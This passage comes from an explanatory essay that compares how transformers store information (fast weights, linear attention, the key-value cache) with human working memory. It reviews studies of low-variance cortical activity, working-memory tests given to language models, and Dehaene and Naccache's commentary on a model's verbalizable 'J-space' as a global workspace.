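| Fast weights | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

Fast weights helped most when the activations had too little room for all the pairs. With 100 units, every network solved the task almost perfectly. Ba and colleagues describe this as a toy task to which their method is very well suited, so it doesn't show how much fast weights help in general. Fast weights also helped, though less, when networks had to recognise handwritten digits from a sequence of small patches. With 50 units, a network with fast weights had an error of 7.2%, compared with 12% for an LSTM. With 200 units, the errors were 0.85% and 1.10%.

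### Weak cues in a matrix of fast weights

Retrieval by dot product gives more weight to features with high variance. Suppose that the two-feature layer, h = 3a·u + 0.3b·v without noise, has stored two vectors with a = +1, the first with b = +1 and the second with b = −1. If the retrieval cue is identical to the first vector, its dot product is 9.09 with the first and 8.91 with the second. Ignoring decay, the network therefore retrieves an almost equal mixture of the two. In this mixture, b's contribution is a thousandth the size of a's, compared with a tenth in the original activations.

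This is because A is a sum of products of activations, much like a covariance matrix. Multiplying by A scales each direction roughly in proportion to its variance, whereas linear discriminant analysis divides by variance. Training can avoid the problem by adjusting the ordinary weights, which determine how strongly h represents each feature. A network that needs b as a cue has to learn to represent it more strongly before writing or reading.

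Fast weights can also help a network recall something stored in its slow weights. Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025), in *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism*, analysed Hopfield networks that had stored too many patterns. When such a network starts near a stored pattern, it first moves closer but then drifts away to an unrelated state. They added a temporary matrix that strengthens connections between units that are active together. This makes the state the network has just visited more stable, as a heavy ball dents a trampoline.

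If the dent forms while the network is close to the stored pattern, the network stays there. Adding the plasticity barely raised the number of patterns the network could reliably store by the conventional measure, but it let the network recover patterns beyond that limit. It worked best when its time constant matched the duration of the network's initial approach to the pattern. The result applies to an idealised network that starts near the right pattern, and Del Gaudio and colleagues do not show that the plasticity would help a network with only a weak cue.

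### Linear attention

In the fast-weight rule, the same vector h serves as the stored content, as the label by which the network finds it and as the later cue. Separating these roles makes the memory more flexible. Let k be a key, which labels an item, and let y be its value, the content to retrieve. A network can store both by updating a matrix M:

M ← λM + ykᵀ

Multiplying M by a query q then returns each value in proportion to the match between its key and the query:

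Mq = Σ λ^(t−τ) y_τ (k_τ · q)

This is a form of linear attention. If y, k and q are all activation vectors h, it reduces to the rule of Ba and colleagues, apart from the factor η.

The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, so items start to interfere with one another. One remedy is the delta rule, which first checks what M already returns for a key and then writes only the difference:

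M ← M + (y − Mk)kᵀ

If k has length one, multiplying the updated matrix by k gives exactly y. The new value replaces the old one instead of adding to it, though the update can still disturb items with overlapping keys. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent language models that use versions of this rule, including Gated Delta Networks and Kimi Linear. It identifies lost detail and interference as the main risks of compressing a text into this kind of state.

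### Queries, keys and values in a transformer

A standard transformer avoids this compression by keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens separately. In each attention head, three learned matrices convert the normalised residual stream vector of a token into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current query with the keys of the current and all earlier tokens, giving each a score

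s = q · k / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to e^s, and averages the values using these weights. Another learned matrix converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the current token's residual stream.

The key and value of an earlier token don't change as the model processes more text, so the model can calculate them once and store them in a key-value cache. In an attention head with 64 dimensions, each token adds 128 numbers to the cache. A matrix for linear attention would contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, so the cache becomes larger than the matrix after 32 tokens and continues to grow.

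The cache keeps each token's entry in full, but loses information when a system deletes entries to save memory or when the session ends. Zhoubian and colleagues therefore classify it as detailed but short-term memory. Some newer models combine a small cache with a recurrent state and add a token to the cache only if a signal such as surprise is high enough. Zhoubian and colleagues warn that such signals can miss information that turns out to be relevant only later.

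### Retrieving an item by a weak feature

Attention can use a weak feature as a cue more easily than raw fast weights can, because the model learns separate matrices for queries and keys. Suppose that two tokens differ only in feature b of the two-feature layer, and that their keys preserve the difference of 0.6 along v. If the current query has strength 80 along v and the head has 64 dimensions, the scores differ by

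0.6 × 80 / √64 = 6

The ratio of the two weights is e⁶, or about 403, so one token receives about 99.8% of the attention. A weaker query would produce the same scores if the key matrix amplified b. For example, the keys could differ by 6 and the query could have a strength of 8.

b accounts for less than 1% of the layer's variance, but it almost completely determines which value the head retrieves. That value may be unrelated to b and may be large, so a small difference at an early token can lead to a large change in the activations at a later one.

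The query must be largely insensitive to a, though. Two keys that differ in a are 6 apart along u, so a strength of 8 along u, only a tenth of the query's strength along v, would give a as much influence as b.

Amplification also increases noise. With the original noise of 0.05 per unit, each score varies by about 0.5, which hardly matters when the difference is 6. If the noise rises to 0.3, each score varies by about 3, and the wrong token receives more attention in about 8% of cases.

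Longer texts also make retrieval harder because all tokens share a fixed total of attention. If one key matches and 100 others each score 6 lower, the matching token receives 80% of the attention. With 1,000 others, it receives only 29%. The head then retrieves less of the stored entry, even though the entry itself is unchanged. A stronger query could compensate if the noise is low enough.

### Hidden from whom?

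Before an attention head retrieves an item, a probe on the current token's residual stream may fail to detect it. The same item may be easy to decode from the key-value cache, or from the residual stream of the earlier token from which the model computed the key and value. Each key and value is a fixed function of activations the model has already computed, so an analyst who has recorded the activations at all positions already has the information in the cache.

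What attention can retrieve depends on the layer as well as the token position. Attention in each layer can read only keys and values computed from the input to that layer. If a model computes an intermediate result at an early token in layer 20, attention heads in layer 21 and later can retrieve it directly for later tokens, but those in layers 1 to 20 cannot. An analyst who probes a later token in layer 15 would therefore miss a result that is already in the cache and that later layers are about to retrieve.

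The Jacobian lens also depends partly on this route, because it includes an activation's effects at later positions. The later tokens are fixed in the passages used to calculate it, so a change in the activation at one position can affect later positions only through their attention to its keys and values.

### Changing what the model has stored

A model may not retrieve information that an analyst finds in its cache. To test whether it does, the analyst can change the cached key or value for an early token before the model processes later ones. Changing the key affects how much later tokens attend to that entry, and changing the value affects what information attention passes to them.

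In the example with two tokens, swapping only the keys or only the values makes the head retrieve the other token's value. Swapping both does not change the head's output, because the head sums over the same key-value pairs in a different order. A null result from swapping whole entries would therefore be no evidence that the model does not use them.

Changing the residual stream at the early token is a less specific test because it affects the keys and values in all later layers, as well as the token's own later computations. For instance, Kuleshova and colleagues disrupted copying by swapping the dark components, which the output layer barely uses, but the swaps could have altered queries, keys and values at once. Copying requires a model to retrieve earlier tokens, so the result shows that retrieval depends on these components. It doesn't show whether they help the model find the right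 token or carry the content it retrieves.

Conversely, changing only the current position leaves the earlier entries intact, as in the experiment that swapped "Spanish" for "French" only at the tokens of the question. Even deleting an entry may not remove the information, because tokens between the original and the current one may already have retrieved it and stored copies in their own keys and values. To test whether the model needs the information at all, an analyst has to find and change those copies too.

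## How far does the comparison with working memory hold?

Brains and transformers can both keep information in their current activity, sometimes too weakly for an analyst to detect, or outside it. In the brain, the outside store would be temporary changes to synapses. In a transformer, it is the key-value cache. People often conflate weak firing with silent synaptic storage because decoding can fail on both. A better decoder could find a memory in weak firing, but not one stored only in synapses, because that memory is absent from the activity.

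### Five points of comparison

| | Weak firing | Silent synaptic storage | Weak feature in current activations | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | In ongoing activity | In the strengths of connections | In the current token's residual stream | In stored vectors from earlier tokens |
| Does it fade? | It lasts as long as the firing | Within seconds, unless new firing renews it | It ends with the token's last layer | No, until the system deletes the entry |
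| How much fits? | Three or four items, shared with silent storage | Three or four items, shared with weak firing | Many features, but only about six unrelated words in the J-space | All the text the model can process at once |
| What brings it back? | Nothing has to | New input to the same synapses | Nothing has to | A query that matches the key |
| Can it change while stored? | Yes | Only through new firing | Yes, at every layer | No, but the model can write new entries |

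*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) uses the typical human estimate of three or four items in its comparison. That estimate covers working memory as a whole, since nobody knows how the brain divides items between firing and synapses.

Like silent synapses, the cache lies outside current activity, but its entries do not fade. Retrieval also differs: in the synaptic theory, an unspecific input can bring back the remembered item, whereas a query that matches all keys equally returns only the average of the stored values.

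Neither store can transform its contents without activity. Between spikes, a synapse only drifts back to its resting strength. If a user gives a model a number and later asks it to add two to it, the entries for the original number don't change, and the model has to compute the sum at a later token. Consistent with this, activity in the recurrent networks of Masse and colleagues persisted more in tasks that required more manipulation.

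The J-space is an active code, because its patterns are present in the activations whenever the lens detects them. Anthropic describes these patterns as smaller in magnitude than other representations, so their closest counterpart in the brain would be weak firing. Impulse experiments have not established how much of human working memory is held in weak firing.

### Low-variance activity in the visual cortex

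If weak firing can hold a memory, low-variance brain activity must be able to carry useful information. Research on perception provides some evidence that it does. In *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) asked whether people can see what the low-variance dimensions of the visual cortex encode.

Han and colleagues started with functional MRI scans of one person who had looked at tens of thousands of photographs of natural scenes. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. They ran PCA on the responses from the midventral visual stream, a series of areas involved in recognising what is in an image. For each component, they collected photographs with extreme values at one end and a comparison set chosen at random. Other people then judged which set contained more similar images.

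Han and colleagues tested 40 components ranked between 1 and 100, in two experiments with 80 and 74 participants. For 18 components, people picked out the photographs at one end as the more similar group more often than chance, after a correction that should leave about one false positive among the 18. The 18 were spread over the whole range, although the first few components held most of the variance. The photographs at one end of component 6 were human and animal faces. Those for component 90 were a mixture with no obvious theme, but people still picked them out more often than chance.

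A follow-up abstract, Han and Bonner (2026), *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, reports an experiment that compared groups of components. Eighty participants saw a reference photograph and chose which of two groups resembled it more. They did as well with components 10–100 as with components 1–10. The task also included components 100–1,000, but the abstract gives no result for them. In a second experiment, with 74 participants, successes again occurred throughout the range of individual components. Both participant numbers match those of the 2025 experiments, so the studies may share some data.

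These experiments are good evidence that a dimension's rank in a PCA is a poor guide to whether it encodes something people can see. They are weaker evidence that the brain uses low-variance activity, because the components come from one person's brain and the judgements come from other people, whose brain activity nobody measured. Photographs that differ slightly in the midventral stream may differ strongly in another area, and the participants could have relied on that area. They also did not do significantly better than chance on 22 of the 40 components. Intervening on the activity itself would be a stricter test, as it is in artificial networks. The participants could look at the photographs while they judged them, so the experiments do not show that low-variance activity can hold information through a delay.

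### What span tests and n-back tests measure

Psychologists estimate working memory with a few standard tasks. In a digit span test, people repeat a list of digits, forwards or backwards. In an operation span test, they check sums while remembering numbers, and in a reading span test they judge sentences while remembering words. The n-back test presents letters one at a time and asks whether each matches the letter n steps earlier.

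de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave all of these to six open language models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters and 30 versions of each prompt. The human scores are rough estimates from published research.

| Task | Accuracy of the six models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
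| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 1-back | 76–99% | 98% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models' very long forward span is little evidence of working memory in the human sense. The digits stay in the model's context, so the task is closer to copying from a page than to the human test, in which a person hears each digit once and has to remember it.

Llama 3.1 8B repeated 50 digits perfectly but scored only 76% on the 1-back test, which requires comparing each letter with the one just before it. Lack of storage cannot explain that score. The model may have misunderstood the task, stopped following the instruction or compared the wrong letters.

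An earlier study attributed GPT-3.5's falling scores on the 2-back and 3-back tests to a human-like capacity limit. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2025) tested a range of open models and found that those with low scores did poorly at least partly because they had a limited understanding of the task and failed to keep following its rule. A model's n-back score can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to how much it can store.

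de Langis and colleagues also tested abilities that depend on control more than storage. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, shape or colour, and the rule changes without warning. The models saw 102 cards, with a new rule every 10–15 turns. All of them scored well below the human level of 70–80%, although some prompts spelled out a strategy, and they did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule. The earlier feedback was still in their context, so they had the information but did not use it properly.

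The models also scored below published human results on a flanker task, which requires responding to the middle letter of a row and ignoring the others. Two models trained to write out their reasoning did better on this task, but not on card sorting. People with a larger working memory tend to do better on such control tasks, but de Langis and colleagues found no similar relationship among the models. That comparison is weak because, with six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

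Newer models fail in similar ways. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, a press summary, reports results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on the Stroop task, which requires naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the colour the word names. Accuracy fell to near zero as the sequences got longer. According to the summary, the models could not suppress the tendency to read the words. This too is a failure of attention or control, because the task does not require remembering anything that has disappeared.

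### Keeping a number that nobody has written down

A test of storage itself must keep the information out of the text. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. After a fixed reply in which the model confirmed that it had chosen, they asked a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers.

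Suppose a model chooses the number i with probability pᵢ, keeps it and answers honestly. It then says yes to i exactly when it has chosen i, so

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no almost every time. It was close to 1 for three models: Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), one version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195). The models answered yes most often to 7.

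Even a sum of 1 does not show that a model has stored a number. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so the model's activations up to that point should also have been the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. Any number stored there would have been the same in all 200 trials, and accurate answers would have been yes to that number only. GPT-4o instead answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Its sum also changed with the range of numbers, from 2.18 for a choice among three to 0.08 for a choice among 20. The value near 1 for ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence.

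The sums near zero are also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models say no because any single guess is probably wrong, but a model with that bias could still favour one number internally. In the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues, a model answered YES to everything although its output scores separated valid from invalid conclusions well. A fairer test would check whether the score for "yes" stands out for one of the ten numbers.

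In another experiment, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. Huang and colleagues recorded a contradiction as soon as none of their 60 objects fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every one of 200 trials, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all the questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of trials. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is keeping the object in mind.

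Their own control experiment casts doubt on this. They told GPT-4o at every step which object to use and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials, compared with 86.5% without this help. Since GPT-4o had nothing to remember in the trials with help, most of its failures must have another cause, such as mistakes in applying the rankings. The other results don't show that GPT-4o kept an object in mind, but this game is a poor measure of whether it did.

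In the last experiment, a number trick, the model had to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and follow instructions to move and remove some until two were left. These two are always equal if the model makes no mistakes. Without written reasoning, models got two equal numbers in 0–26% of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded every time. This does not require memory for hidden numbers either, because the instructions remain in the context and a model can pick any four numbers at the end and work through the steps in writing.

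The newest of these models dates from April 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The results may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Hoza (2025) found in *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game* that both the prompt and the choice of model significantly affected performance.

Testing whether the model has stored a number would require examining its activations. Researchers could search them for a number while the model processes the reply that confirms its choice, replace that number with another, and check whether the later answers change. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether the model has chosen no number or has chosen one but doesn't use it.

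### The J-space and the brain's workspace

Dehaene and Naccache's commentary concerns the theory of the global neuronal workspace, which they helped to develop and which differs from the usual accounts of working memory. In this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long connections amplifies it, sustains it and makes it available to all these processes. In *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed*, Shanahan and Baars call conflating this workspace with working memory a common misunderstanding. A system could share information widely without being able to keep it through a delay, and most of the J-space experiments test sharing.

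Dehaene and Naccache accept much of the comparison when it comes to how information is shared. The J-space contains what the model could report, and many parts of the model write to it and read from it. The model can use the same content for different tasks, as in the swaps of one country for another. Deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space, while routine processing mostly takes place outside it. They find it especially interesting that this organisation emerged from training without being designed.

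They are more doubtful about ignition, the sudden, all-or-none change that occurs when information enters the brain's workspace, about 250 ms after a stimulus. To test for it, they proposed showing a model images at varying contrast and checking whether J-space activity switches on abruptly while activity in earlier layers rises gradually. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test with ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one possibility. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states that it is still unclear whether this matches the sharp competition in the brain.

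Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the J-space's apparent capacity of 25 concepts. The word-list experiment's count of about six is much closer to estimates of human capacity, but it adds up words found across many layers, so the similar numbers may not reflect a similar limit. The theory also predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the layer.

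The commentary treats the transformer's lack of recurrence as a key difference from the brain. Loops between brain areas sustain the contents of the workspace and keep the brain active even without input. A transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache mention two possible substitutes for loops. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, much as the brain does over time, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The Anthropic team also acknowledges that information spreads within a single pass rather than through loops.

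Both substitutes are limited in how they maintain information. A pass through the layers ends after a fixed number of steps. Writing a token starts a new pass, but that pass can get earlier information only from the cache or the written words. Dehaene and Naccache also note that attention can reach both recent and distant tokens, which probably gives a model a very different sense of time from a person's.

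The evidence for a similarity in control is better. In one experiment that the commentary prompted, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in early J-space layers hardly affected its ability to name France. But when it had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. The early J-space thus seems to help the model suppress an automatic answer, which is the ability that the Stroop and flanker tasks measure.

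Models other than Claude also have some control over their internal activity. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* compared activations in models from several families when they were told to think about something and when they were told not to. The difference generally appeared in the second half of the layers, and larger models did not show more control. Both instructions mention the concept, so the mention alone cannot explain the difference. However, the models can attend to the instruction throughout, so the result is not evidence that they store the concept.

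The closest test of maintenance adapts trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one signal predicts another. This learning seems to require conscious access if the first signal ends a second or two before the other begins. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

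Dehaene and Naccache consider this very promising. The result fits the idea that the J-space carries "violin" across the gap, but "violin" also stays in the cache, where attention can reach it directly from the end of the sequence. Removing the J-space may therefore have disrupted retrieval, or the use of the rule, without disrupting storage. Longer gaps may also make the task harder. Removing the J-space only at the words in between would help separate these explanations. If the model still predicted "river", it would not need the J-space to carry "violin" across the gap.
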